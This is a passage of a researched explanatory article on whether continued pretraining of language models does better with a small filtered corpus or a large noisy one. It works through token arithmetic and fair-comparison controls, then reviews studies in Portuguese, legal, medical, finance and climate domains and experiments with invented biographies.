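# Does more data help continued pretraining when the extra data is noisy?

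## What is compared when a small filtered corpus is set against a large noisy one?

Continued pretraining is the further training of a pretrained language model on raw text, with the same kind of objective as before. Developers usually do it to teach the model a domain (medicine, law, code) or a language that the original training barely covered. They can filter a big web scrape down to a small corpus in which most of the text is worth learning from, or they can use the whole scrape, which contains more worthwhile text in total but mixes it with a lot of material that teaches little. Whether more data helps is a question about this choice, and it can't be answered without specifying which quantity of data increases.

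### What continued pretraining is, and why people do it

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a passage, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that did. Some models fill in masked (hidden) tokens instead, and *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes continued pretraining with either objective. Neither objective needs human labels, so any text can be used.

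Pretraining from scratch starts with random weights and takes a very large amount of text. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, an open model with 9 billion parameters from a European consortium, took about 10 trillion tokens and 1,024 GPUs. Continued pretraining starts with the weights of a pretrained model and usually takes a small fraction as much text. Fine-tuning, which often follows, uses examples of a task, such as a question with its answer or a film review with the label "positive".

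The terms are not quite settled. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, use "continual pre-training" to mean adapting a model to new domains, languages or time periods without restarting training. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, reserve "continued pretraining" for a complete switch to specialised text and use "midtraining" when some general text stays in the mix, though they note that in practice both are often just more next-token prediction. For convenience, "continued pretraining" is used here in the broad sense, with or without general text.

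The main reason to continue pretraining an existing model rather than start from scratch is to save compute. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) trained the same 1.1-billion-parameter architecture on 120 billion Portuguese tokens from two starting points: random weights, and a checkpoint of TinyLlama, a small model already trained on a trillion tokens of English. On 14 Portuguese tasks, scored so that random guessing earns 0 and perfect answers earn 100, the model trained from random weights reached 11.7 and the continued one 27.1. A second pass over the Portuguese text raised the from-scratch model only to 14.9, still below the 17.4 that the English checkpoint scored before any Portuguese training.

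Developers of very large models do the same thing. To build its coding model Composer 2, the software company Cursor continued pretraining Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, on a mix dominated by code before starting reinforcement learning (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). The main risk is catastrophic forgetting. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) warns that a model can lose general abilities while it learns from the new text. Tests limited to the new domain will not detect this loss.

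### An early version of the question

In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) compared continued pretraining on a large corpus and a tiny one. They started from RoBERTa, a masked-token model, and worked in four domains: biomedicine, computer science, news and product reviews. In one condition, they trained RoBERTa for one pass over 2 to 8 billion tokens from the domain. In another, they trained it for 100 passes over only the unlabelled training text of the task they would later test it on, which had between about 500 and 115,000 examples.

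After fine-tuning, the tiny task corpus gave a higher average score than the domain corpus on five of eight tasks. Some of those leads were very small (87.7 against 87.6 on one biomedical task), and the widest gap favoured the domain corpus, 75.4 to 67.4, on a task about why papers cite each other. Training on domain text and then task text gave the best score on seven of the eight tasks.

On a biomedical task that the researchers had cut down to 500 labelled examples, RoBERTa scored 83.4 after continued pretraining on 27 megabytes of unlabelled text from the task's own source, and 82.5 after training on 47 gigabytes of general biomedical papers. To test whether any extra text would help, they also adapted RoBERTa to a domain unrelated to the task. This lowered the score on five tasks, left one unchanged and raised two.

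The study showed early on that a small corpus can compete with one many times its size. It does not settle how a small filtered corpus compares with a large noisy one, because the large corpora held published papers, news articles and reviews rather than raw web text, and the corpora differed more in relevance than in cleanliness. The runs also differed greatly in length. On the cut-down biomedical task, training on the domain corpus took nearly 60 times as long as training on the task text.

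### Pools, filters and noise

In more recent work, the large corpus is typically a pool of web text, and the small one is whatever a filter keeps of it. The rest is presumed to be noise, meaning text from which a model learns little or nothing about the target, or learns something false. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026), a study of pretraining from scratch, gives templated listings, directory dumps, boilerplate and fragments of advertisements as typical examples from the web. Such pages have many surface patterns, but few of them carry over to other text. A page that confidently states wrong drug doses would be an example of noise that is false.

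The useful share of a corpus, sometimes called signal concentration, is the fraction that helps a model learn what the evaluation measures. It therefore depends on the evaluation as well as the corpus. A page of football results is useful for a sports quiz but noise for a medical exam.

Filters vary widely in strictness, meaning how little of the pool they keep. For experiments in pretraining from scratch, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied five filters to the same sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The loosest only required a document to contain at least two very common English words, such as "the" or "of", and kept 50.4% of the tokens. The strictest, a full pipeline with deduplication and a quality classifier, kept 2.1%. A project can also grade its text instead of making one cut. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*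 (2026) describes a continued-pretraining project with about 691 billion tokens of Indic-language text that gives each document a score and a high, medium or low tier.

Filters keep some bad pages and discard some good ones. The Portuguese classifier for educational pages that Almeida and colleagues built had precision and recall of 0.77 at the usual threshold, so 23% of the pages it kept should have been discarded, and it discarded 23% of the pages it should have kept. These figures treat the ratings of GPT-4o, another language model, as correct. GPT-4o rated educational value, which is only a proxy for usefulness on any particular test.

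A filter like this also changes the composition of the corpus, meaning the proportions of topics, sources, classes and quality levels. It may shift the class balance, which is how evenly the corpus divides among the categories that matter for the evaluation. If the remaining medical text is nearly all cardiology, a higher share of useful text may not help much on a question about skin disease.

### A worked example

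Suppose a pool of 10 billion tokens contains 1 billion useful ones, or 10%. A filter keeps 1.2 billion tokens, of which 0.9 billion, or 75%, are useful. This is a good filter because it removes 8.7 billion tokens of noise and only 0.1 billion useful ones.

The sizes just given are in unique tokens, which count each token of a corpus's running text once, however many times the model trains on it. The word "the" on two separate pages counts as two unique tokens. Training tokens are all the tokens the model processes during a run, including repeats. An epoch is one full pass over a corpus, so the number of epochs is training tokens divided by unique tokens.

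| Training tokens | Corpus | Epochs | Exposures to useful tokens | Different useful tokens met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4B | Pool | 0.24 | 0.24B | 0.24B |
| 2.4B | Filtered | 2 | 1.8B | 0.9B |
| 20B | Pool | 2 | 2B | 1B |
| 20B | Filtered | about 17 | 15B | 0.9B |

In the short training run, the filtered corpus gives the model seven and a half times as many exposures to useful text as the noisy pool does, and nearly four times as much distinct useful text. The pool contains more useful tokens, but training ends before the model sees most of them.

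In the long training run, the filtered corpus still gives the model 7.5 times as many exposures to useful tokens as the pool does, because that ratio depends only on the useful shares (75% against 10%). But those exposures come from about 17 passes over the same 0.9 billion tokens, and a model eventually learns little from repeated text. A model trained on the pool has by then seen all of its useful tokens, including the 0.1 billion that the filter removed.

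"More data" can mean more unique tokens, in which case the unfiltered pool always has more. It can mean more training tokens, which depends on the length of the run and can increase with either corpus. Or it can mean more useful tokens, in which case the answer depends on whether we count the useful tokens in the corpus, those the model sees at least once, or all the times it sees them, including repeats. Filtering this pool reduces the unique tokens by 88%, raises the useful share from 10% to 75%, multiplies the number of epochs at any fixed training budget by more than eight, and probably changes the mix of topics. If the model trained on the filtered corpus does better, any of these changes might be the reason.

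The crossover is the training budget at which the larger, noisier corpus starts to give the better model. Mohri and colleagues saw such crossings in the loss curves of their larger models, all trained from scratch. The example's arithmetic suggests where to look for one. After 9 billion training tokens, the pool run has covered 0.9 billion different useful tokens, as many as the filtered corpus contains. Before that point, the pool is behind in both exposures and variety. If it still gave the better model, the cause would have to be something the table leaves out, such as harm from repetition or useful content in the text counted as noise. After that point, the pool is ahead in variety, but by at most 0.1 billion tokens. A sloppier filter that kept only half of the useful text would lower the point to 5 billion training tokens.

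### Making the comparison fair

Each half of the table is a token-matched comparison, meaning that every model in it processes the same number of training tokens. Longer training therefore can't explain why one model did better than another in the same half, but the corpora still differ in size and composition.

A control run on a random subset of the unfiltered pool, cut to the size of the filtered set, helps separate the effect of filtering from the effect of size. In the example, the subset would have 1.2 billion tokens, of which about 0.12 billion are useful. Over 2.4 billion training tokens, the model would pass through it twice, as it does with the filtered set. The two runs match in unique tokens, training tokens and epochs, so any difference between them comes from what the filter selected. Comparing the random subset with the full pool at the same budget tests size instead, since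 both have a useful share of 10% and both give 0.24 billion exposures to useful tokens. These runs differ only in that the subset shows the model each useful token twice, while the pool shows it twice as many useful tokens once each.

Real experiments usually change several things at once. In *Curió-Edu 7B*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) continued pretraining LLaMA-2 7B, a mostly English model, on Portuguese text. They compared 100 billion unfiltered tokens, seen once, with about 10 billion tokens of educational and scientific pages, seen twice. The unfiltered run had about ten times as many unique tokens and five times as many training tokens, and its mix of topics was different. The researchers therefore added a comparison with a random 20 billion tokens of the unfiltered corpus. This comparison is token-matched, but it is not quite a random-subset control, because the random sample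 has twice as many unique tokens as the filtered set and is seen only once. It is still much more informative than the first comparison alone.

### Two ways to say which model is better

Researchers usually judge the result by loss or by benchmark accuracy. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text that it did not train on, so lower is better. It is the average of $-\log p$ over all the tokens in the text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary that Mohri and colleagues used would score about 10.8, and their best model on unfiltered text reached 3.37. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 3.37 is a perplexity of about 29, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 29 equally likely tokens. Pachocki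 (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity as a common yardstick for AI developers.

Benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions that the model gets right, often rescaled, as in the Portuguese scores above, so that random guessing scores zero. It is closer than loss to what people want from a model, but Mohri and colleagues preferred loss partly because it gives smoother measurements than common question-answering tests, which tend to be small. Accuracy also had a reputation for being hard to predict from the training budget. However, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that a simple power law describes it well on several popular tests when the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed.

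Loss on held-out text and performance on later tasks often agree, but they can disagree. Cursor continued pretraining a smaller model at three levels of compute, gave each version the same reinforcement learning, and found that versions with lower loss beforehand earned higher reward afterwards. When Gururangan and colleagues adapted RoBERTa to news, however, its loss on held-out news rose from 1.08 to 1.16, while its average score at detecting partisan articles also rose, from 86.6 to 88.2. That gain may well be due to chance, because the test set had only 65 articles and the standard deviation between runs was almost 6 points.

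Loss also depends on the text it is measured on. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) point out in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss figures OpenAI published in November 2026 were all measured on one fixed set of held-out text from the company's own codebase. The choice of text can bias a comparison between a filtered and an unfiltered corpus. Held-out text from the raw pool favours the unfiltered corpus because it rewards a model for predicting menus and boilerplate, while held-out text from the filtered set favours the filtered corpus. Mohri and colleagues averaged loss over a cleaned web corpus, a collection of educational pages and a set of synthetic texts. All three are much closer to what a strict filter keeps than to what it discards, so this choice, if anything, put the unfiltered pool at a disadvantage.

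## When has a small filtered corpus won in continued pretraining?

Researchers who have continued pretraining the same model on a small selected corpus and on a much larger one have mostly found that the small one works at least as well, even with a tenth of the tokens. They usually judged the models by test questions rather than loss on held-out text. The gains are largest on tests that resemble the text the filter was designed to select, and some margins are too small to distinguish from chance.

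### A tenth of a Portuguese web corpus

The most striking result comes from the Portuguese experiment introduced above, in which Almeida and colleagues continued pretraining LLaMA-2 7B on either 100 billion tokens of web text or two passes over about 10 billion tokens. Only about 0.05% of LLaMA-2's original training text was Portuguese, which is a reason to expect the larger corpus to help more.

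The researchers built the small corpus from pages that their classifiers scored above 2.5 for educational value or for science and technology content. They tested the models on PoETa V2, a set of more than 40 Portuguese tasks, normalising the scores as in their earlier work. LLaMA-2 scored 29.2 before any Portuguese training, 34.61 after the 100 billion unfiltered tokens and 37.57 after the filtered ones, which took a fifth of the computation. The filtered run led by more when both runs used 20 billion training tokens.

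The 37.57 comes from the paper's main table, but the text lists the same model at 36.3 in one place and 37.6 in another. The filtered corpus wins whichever figure is used, by a margin of about 1.7 or 3 points.

The filtered run passed 32 points within its first 5 billion tokens, less than halfway through its first pass. The unfiltered run climbed slowly, peaked at about 34.5 after 80 billion tokens and then stayed flat. By then the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) had fallen far below its peak, so the plateau doesn't prove that more web text would have been useless.

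The researchers repeated the comparison with the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, and there the filtered corpus lost, 13.7 to 14.4. Some of the categories behind the averages show how differently the two models responded:

| Tasks | 7B, unfiltered | 7B, filtered | 1.1B, unfiltered | 1.1B, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34.61 | 37.57 | 14.4 | 13.7 |
| General knowledge | 37.57 | 46.5 | 19.25 | 17.55 |
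| Exams | 22.15 | 29.91 | −0.8 | −2.46 |
| Mathematics | 10.52 | 14.35 | 4.98 | 0.73 |
| Common sense | 35.73 | 35.89 | 13.17 | 13.69 |
| Text understanding | 23.77 | 23.81 | 9.68 | 5.79 |
| Social media | 39.19 | 40.96 | 10.59 | 18.87 |
| Ethics | 34.68 | 36.42 | 9.47 | 3.06 |

With the 7B model, the biggest gains are in general knowledge and exams, as one would hope from educational pages. Scores on common sense and text understanding are tied. The researchers had expected improvements mainly in exams and mathematics. They suggest that the wider gains came partly from removing low-quality documents, but they did not test this separately.

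The filtered corpus's defeat at 1.1 billion parameters is less clear than its win at 7 billion. Both small models score below random guessing on exams, so those scores don't help compare the corpora. The overall gap of 0.7 points is small compared with the differences in individual categories, which range from 8 points up on social media to 6 points down on ethics. The paper's text also gives slightly different totals for these two models, 14.1 and 14.6. It is fair to say that the filtered corpus roughly kept pace with only a fifth as much training, but did not win.

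The 100 billion "unfiltered" tokens had already gone through extensive cleaning and deduplication and lacked only the last step, selection by content. The result favours educational pages over ordinary decent web pages, but it does not measure the harm that spam or broken text would do.

### One subject from a general crawl

A filter can select by subject instead of quality. In *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025) started with about 58 billion tokens of Portuguese pages from ClueWeb 2022, a crawl from a commercial search engine. They had removed material that was not ordinary prose, such as tables and long lists, but had not selected pages by topic.

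GPT-4o then graded a sample of the pages from 0 to 5 on how closely they related to law, medicine and accounting. Smaller classifiers, trained on those grades, scored the whole crawl. For law, the researchers kept pages that scored above 3, which came to 8.4 billion tokens. Medical and accounting pages were much scarcer, so the researchers had to lower the threshold to 1.4 for medicine and 1.0 for accounting to reach the same size. Those two corpora must contain a lot of text that is only loosely related to the subject.

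The base models were the 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Each was trained separately on each of the three subsets and on the full crawl. Every run used 58.7 billion training tokens, which meant one pass over the crawl or seven over a subset.

The tests were Brazilian professional exams from 2023 and 2024, including 478 questions from the bar exam and 368 from the exam for doctors who trained abroad. The metric was the perplexity of the correct answer letter, which is 4 when a model gives four options equal probability.

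The specialised models had lower perplexity than the general ones at all four sizes and in all three subjects, including medicine and accounting, where the filter was loose. In law, the general model reached its lowest perplexity after 1.6 times as many training tokens as the specialised one at 1.5 billion parameters, and after 4.3 times as many at 14 billion. The researchers had expected this ratio to fall as the models grew, reasoning that a large model has room to learn both the specialised and the general material.

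The ratio grew to 4.3 because the largest legal model peaked sooner. It was at its best after 12.6 billion tokens, or one and a half passes over the subset, while the smallest took 33.6 billion, or four passes. Multiplying these figures by their ratios puts the general models' best point at about 54 billion tokens in both cases, close to the end of the crawl. The earlier peak doesn't establish that the largest legal model learned faster, because it may instead have started to overfit sooner, memorising the repeated pages rather than learning anything that carried over to the exam. Either way, it reached a lower perplexity than the general model with less than a quarter of the training.

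The researchers also used the exam questions themselves to choose each run's best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training) for the comparison. This hides any damage from the later passes, so someone who trained for all seven passes and used the final model might see a smaller advantage, or none.

The researchers checked whether the topic filters had simply picked better-written pages, in which case the specialised models should also have done well on general exams. On 1,527 questions from recent Portuguese-language exams, excluding law, medicine and accounting, the models trained on the full crawl did better, so most of the text that was noise for the bar exam was useful for a general one.

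Results on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge in English, give some idea of forgetting, because Qwen2.5 had presumably learned most of that knowledge in its original training. As model size increased, the specialised models retained more than the general ones. Malaquias Junior and colleagues attribute this to the shorter training before the best checkpoint. That is a benefit of stopping early, which a small corpus made possible, and not a sign that legal text protects knowledge of other subjects.

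### Several passes over a subset, and the stability gap

*Efficient Domain Continual pretraining by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to prefer a small corpus even when noise is not the main concern. They continued pretraining OpenLLaMA-3B on medical text and found that its accuracy on medical questions fell over the first 5 billion tokens, then recovered and rose. They call this dip the stability gap, a term from research on image classifiers. During the dip, the model still got steadily better at predicting medical text, as measured by its perplexity on encyclopedia entries about medicine.

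In their explanation, each training update combines a pull towards the new text (plasticity) with a pull towards keeping what the model could already do (stability). At first plasticity dominates and disturbs general skills, such as following the instructions in a question. A large corpus keeps supplying unfamiliar text, so the disturbance lasts. With a small corpus, the second pass contains nothing new, so the balance returns sooner.

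Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Scores on common-sense questions fell and recovered in the same way, and the network's lower layers at first changed more, relative to their original weights, than its upper layers. This evidence is only suggestive because the experiments do not manipulate the two pulls directly.

To build the large corpus, Guo and colleagues ranked the documents in RefinedWeb, a cleaned web dataset, by how well a very simple language model could predict them. They had trained this model on about 6,000 encyclopedia entries on medical terms, so low perplexity meant that a document read like medical reference text. They kept the lowest-perplexity documents, 50 billion tokens in total. The large corpus was therefore already filtered, and the small corpus came from a stricter cutoff on the same ranking.

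OpenLLaMA-3B averaged 36.2% on four sets of medical questions before continued pretraining and 37.4% after one pass over the 50 billion tokens. With the researchers' own recipe, it reached 40.7% after 20 billion training tokens (four passes over 5 billion). In a parallel experiment in law, the original model scored 35.5%, compared with 37.4% after training on the large corpus and 39.7% with the recipe.

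However, the recipe combines three changes: it repeats a small corpus, uses only the most medical text, and fills 18% of each pass with general material, sampled afresh each time from the other sources in Llama's original mix. The general material probably matters a lot. A run that mixed 10 billion tokens of general web text into the large medical corpus reached 39.5%, nearly two-thirds of the way from 37.4% to 40.7%. If the effects are additive, repetition and stricter selection together account for little more than one percentage point.

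The learning rate may also have differed. The paper's appendix lists a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the medical training runs but 3 × 10⁻⁵ for OpenLLaMA-3B under the new recipe, and Guo and colleagues report that the higher rate harms this model. If the single pass over the large corpus used the higher rate, part of its deficit came from the learning rate rather than the data. The researchers also chose the 5-billion-token size by its results on medical test questions, an advantage the large corpus did not have. With 1 billion tokens, the model started well but soon overfitted, and with 10 billion, the dip returned.

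In one follow-up run, which is more informative than the headline result, they trained for five passes on 5 billion tokens drawn at random from the 50 billion. The model recovered from the dip faster than it did during the single pass over all the data, and it peaked in the fourth pass. Cleaner text can't explain the faster recovery, because the subset was random. Training on the 5 billion most medical tokens worked better than training on the random ones, which suggests that selection had a separate benefit.

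Guo and colleagues saw something similar with Pythia-410M, a much smaller model, on general web text. Seven passes over 11 billion random tokens gave higher peak performance than one pass over 100 billion. Filtering for text that resembled Wikipedia did not help, so filtering does not explain the smaller corpus's advantage in that experiment.

The medical gains are uneven. Three of the four test sets mostly have four answer options per question, and OpenLLaMA-3B started within one percentage point of random guessing on all three. More than half of the recipe's advantage over the large corpus comes from one of them, MedMCQA, where accuracy rose from 26.1% to 34.0%.

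The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on each task after continued pretraining. Its average score was 69.8% with fine-tuning alone, 70.8% when it was first trained on the 50-billion-token corpus, and 76.7% when it was first trained with the recipe. MedMCQA, where the score went from 61.8% to 81.4%, again accounts for most of the difference, contributing over four-fifths of the 5.9-point gap between the recipe and the larger corpus. Before fine-tuning, the recipe had slightly lowered Llama-3-8B's average medical score.

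### Selecting within a specialised corpus

The claim that 10% of a corpus can be enough is older than these studies. In *Efficient Continual Pre-training for Building Domain Specific Large Language Models*, Xie, Aggarwal and Ahmad (2023) built a corpus of 23.9 billion tokens from financial news and company filings with the US securities regulator. They trained Pythia-1B for one pass on the whole corpus, on 10% taken without selection, or on 10% chosen by some rule. The scores below are F1, which balances precision and recall, averaged over four finance tasks and ten evaluations with different random seeds.

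| Training text | Training tokens | Average F1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 53.14 | 7.5 |
| Whole corpus | 23.9B | 55.14 | 2.5 |
| A tenth, without selection | 2.39B | 54.34 | 8.9 |
| The tenth most similar to the tasks | 2.39B | 59.76 | 9.7 |
| The tenth with the most varied grammar | 2.39B | 58.43 | 8.3 |
| The tenth with the highest perplexity | 2.39B | 51.83 | 13.1 |

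Xie and colleagues conclude that adding more data to the best tenth hurts, but their results support only a weaker claim. The best subset's lead is 4.6 points, about half its standard deviation, and comes largely from one task, headline classification, where the score rose from 53.34 to 71.56. The whole corpus did better on two of the four tasks.

The choice of rule mattered more than the amount of text. The researchers tried eight rules, and five beat the whole corpus. The other three left the model worse than it was before any finance training. Even the best criterion, similarity to the tasks, gave only 51.63 when they used it to weight a random draw instead of taking the top tenth. This criterion also required unlabelled text from the tasks, which a developer of a general finance model might not have. Training on that task text alone, only 0.24 million tokens, gave 57.13, again above the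 whole corpus, though with a standard deviation of 13.2.

*OPUS* (2026) tested data selection on a larger model, continuing the pretraining of Qwen3-8B-Base on 0.5, 1 or 1.5 billion tokens selected from SciencePedia, a science corpus. Training on the selected tokens was competitive with training on all 3 billion and sometimes did better. This is a mild test of whether less data can be enough, because the largest selection was still half of the full corpus.

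Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, report larger gains from selection, but for a different comparison. They selected from about 45 billion tokens of medical papers and abstracts. They used Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to a small change in each weight. For each candidate document, they computed how training on it would change the weights, looking separately at those that existing abilities depend on and those the model could change more freely. They chose a set of documents whose effects overlapped as little as possible.

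TinyLlama gained an average of 5.5 points on two sets of biomedical questions after training on 4 billion selected tokens, compared with 0.2 points after training on 4 billion random tokens. Its scores on general tests fell by 0.4 points with the selected text and 3.5 with the random text. With 10 billion tokens, Llama-3.1-8B gained 4.4 points from selected text and 0.5 from random.

Every method in these comparisons had the same budget, and none trained on the whole 45 billion tokens. The results therefore show which 4 billion tokens to pick, but not whether 4 billion well-chosen tokens beat the full pool. Random text did poorly, but that is only weak evidence about the full pool, because the random sample was less than a tenth of it and the unfiltered Portuguese run kept improving for about 80 billion tokens. Selection also took about 42% of all the GPU time at the 4-billion-token budget,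 so the saving in tokens overstates the saving in computation.

Zhao and colleagues also found that picking the documents with the highest perplexity beat random selection for both of their models. In the finance study, the equivalent rule did worse than no training, so a filter's results on one pool are a poor guide to its results on another. High-perplexity text may be new knowledge in medical papers and something less useful in news and filings, but neither study tests this.

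### Adding web text to academic text

Yu, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Climate-ModernBERT*, started with a small corpus of 1.28 billion tokens of academic articles, news and reports about climate, and added to it. The additional text was about 5 billion tokens of web pages and 0.14 billion tokens of synthetic text that a language model had written from excerpts of the academic sources. The web pages came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection that already favours educational content, and each contained at least one of 166 climate terms. The added text was broader than the academic corpus, but it was not low-quality.

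The researchers continued pretraining ModernBERT-base, a masked-token model with 150 million parameters, on every combination of the three sources. Each run made three passes over the corpus at a constant learning rate, then three more while the rate fell towards zero. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on nine climate tasks, such as detecting corporate pledges, and averaged the F1 scores. The original model scored 73.5 ± 1.7 on the same tasks.

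| Corpus | Unique tokens | After first stage | After final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 1.28B | 75.3 ± 1.1 | 74.4 ± 2.4 |
| Web | 5B | 73.2 ± 0.8 | 74.4 ± 1.4 |
| Synthetic | 0.14B | 73.4 ± 1.3 | 74.5 ± 1.4 |
| Academic and synthetic | 1.42B | 74.8 ± 1.3 | 74.5 ± 1.5 |
| Academic and web | 6.28B | 74.3 ± 1.0 | 74.7 ± 1.6 |
| Synthetic and web | 5.14B | 74.2 ± 1.4 | 74.1 ± 1.4 |
| All three | 6.42B | 74.0 ± 1.2 | 74.6 ± 1.7 |

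After the final stage, the seven averages lie between 74.1 and 74.7, a spread smaller than any of the standard deviations, which run from 1.4 to 2.4. Adding the web pages to the academic text increased the training tokens about fivefold, from roughly 8 billion to 38 billion, and changed the average by 0.3 points. On these figures, neither the larger corpus nor the academic text alone has a clear advantage. The synthetic corpus did just as well with about a fortieth as many tokens as all three sources combined.

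Yu and colleagues argue that academic text is the best of the three sources. The first-stage results give this some support, since the academic corpus alone scored 75.3 and each addition lowered the average, but its lead disappeared in the final stage.

Which model does better also depends on the task. After the final stage, the model trained on all three sources scored 59.5 at identifying commitments and actions, while the one trained on academic text alone scored 68.7. The three-source model was better at telling specific statements from vague ones, scoring 71.5 against 67.3. Both differences are larger than the deviations for those tasks, but those deviations cover only repeated fine-tuning, not repeated pretraining.

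The additional text may have contained something useful that ordinary training on a mixture didn't capture. When the researchers trained a separate model on each of the three sources and averaged their weights, the result scored 76.3 ± 1.9, compared with 74.6 for a single model trained on all the text. Leaving the academic model out of the average lowered the score by 4.0 points, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by 1.5. These differences, too, are not large relative to the noise, but they are a reason not to treat the web pages as worthless.

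### Where the results agree, and the exceptions

Filtering has helped most reliably when it selected text similar to the test. Educational pages helped a 7B model most with exams and general knowledge, and legal pages helped with the bar exam. The best finance subset was text that resembled the finance tasks. When Malaquias Junior and colleagues switched to general exams, the unfiltered crawl gave better results.

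The 1.1-billion-parameter Portuguese model does not fit this pattern, because it used the same filter and tests as the 7B model. Its small size alone can't explain the exception, since the 1.5B version of Qwen2.5 did better with filtered legal text than with the full crawl, and Pythia-1B did better with most of the selected finance subsets than with the whole corpus. The climate results are a milder exception, because the final averages favour neither the small corpus nor the large one.

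None of the large corpora was a raw scrape. The Portuguese one had been cleaned and deduplicated, the medical one was the most medical part of a cleaned web dataset, and the finance one consisted of news and official filings. The noise in these studies is mostly readable text about other subjects, or text about the right subject with little to learn from. The studies provide almost no evidence about corpora full of spam, garbled pages or false statements.

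These comparisons also involved little repetition of the small corpora. The models trained for two passes over the Portuguese corpus, one over the finance subsets, and four or five over the medical subset. The legal models trained for seven passes, but the reported results come from their best checkpoints, after one and a half passes for the largest model and four for the smallest. No model trained on a small corpus for even ten passes, compared with 17 in the earlier worked example, so the larger corpus could still overtake the small one in a longer run.

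## Does diluting useful text weaken what the model learns from it?

Measuring what noise does by itself requires keeping the useful text fixed and adding other text to it. Comparing a filtered corpus with its unfiltered pool doesn't do this, because a filter usually discards some useful text along with the noise. If the training budget stays fixed as text is added, the model sees the useful text fewer times. Even if the budget grows to make up for this, the added text may take up some of the model's limited capacity or disturb what it has learned. Nearly all of the controlled evidence on this second effect comes from models trained from scratch, often small ones learning invented facts, though one study also tested continued pretraining.

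### Fewer exposures

At a fixed training budget, adding other text means the model makes fewer passes over the useful text. With 1 billion useful tokens and a budget of 10 billion, the model makes ten passes. Adding 7 billion other tokens cuts that to 1.25, and getting back to ten requires training on 80 billion tokens.

This displacement does the same harm whether the added text is spam or good prose about another subject, and more compute removes that harm completely. None of the continued-pretraining comparisons described so far held the number of exposures to useful text constant, so displacement alone might explain many of the cases where a smaller corpus did better.

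### Measuring what a model has stored

To test whether noisy data does harm beyond displacing useful text, researchers need to measure how much of the useful text a model has learned. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) made this possible in *Physics of Language Models* by using biographies of invented people. Each person has a gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, all chosen at random from fixed lists. A model can't work out these values from general knowledge, so it has to store them. The lists allow about $2.1 \times 10^{14}$ combinations, so each person's details contain $\log_2(2.1 \times 10^{14})$, or about 47.6, bits of information.

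The loss on those details shows how many of the bits the model has stored. For $N$ people and a model with $P$ parameters, the number of bits per parameter is

$$R = \frac{N \log_2 (N_0 / e^{\ell_{\text{name}}}) + N \log_2 (S_0 / e^{\ell_{\text{value}}})}{P}$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of possible names (160 million), $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of details, and the two $\ell$ terms are the model's average losses on a whole name and on one person's whole set of details. Neither loss includes the wording around the facts. A model that guessed blindly among all combinations would have $\ell_{\text{value}} = \ln S_0$, making the second term zero. Perfect recall would give a loss of zero and the full 47.6 bits per person.

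Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch only on biographies. The models stored at most about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and at most about 1 bit after 100. An exposure is one appearance of the fact in any wording, and the wording normally changed each time, so 1,000 exposures are not the same as 1,000 epochs over identical text. At 2 bits per parameter, storing a million biographies (about 55 million bits, including the names) would require a model of roughly 27 million parameters.

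Other experiments also find that storage capacity grows linearly with parameter count, but they don't support the figure of 2 bits per parameter. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports linear growth. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds it with random labels, at only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

### Junk text with the exposures held constant

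Allen-Zhu and Li then made the useful biographies one-eighth of the training tokens. The other seven-eighths were biographies of people from a separate pool of 100 million, which served as junk. They trained eight times longer, so the model still saw each useful fact 100 times. The junk therefore displaced no useful text, yet the amount of information the model stored about the useful people fell by a factor of up to 20.

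The table converts their reported factors into approximate bits per parameter for the useful facts. Run lengths are relative to 100 exposures without junk.

| Exposures per useful fact | Run length with junk | No junk | Seven-eighths junk | Junk, with useful text marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 300 | 24 | – | 0.33 | 1 |
| 600 | 48 | – | 0.67 | – |
| 1,000 | 80 | 2 | 0.77 | – |

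More exposures recover much of the loss, but they require much more training. The paper reports a 1.3-fold loss at 1,000 exposures, but that is relative to 100 exposures without junk. Relative to 1,000 exposures without junk, the loss is still about 2.6-fold.

The junk mainly made the model learn the useful facts more slowly. It can't have used up the model's capacity, because there were so many junk people that each appeared about once or less on average, and Allen-Zhu and Li judge that the model learned a negligible amount about them.

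When the junk biographies repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, the model stored as much useful knowledge as it did without junk. The useful share was still one-eighth, and each useful fact still had 100 exposures. A plausible reason is that the model soon learned the repeated facts, after which the junk hardly changed its weights. A useful share of 12.5% can therefore severely reduce what the model learns or do no harm beyond requiring a longer training run, depending on how repetitive the junk is.

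### Marking where text comes from

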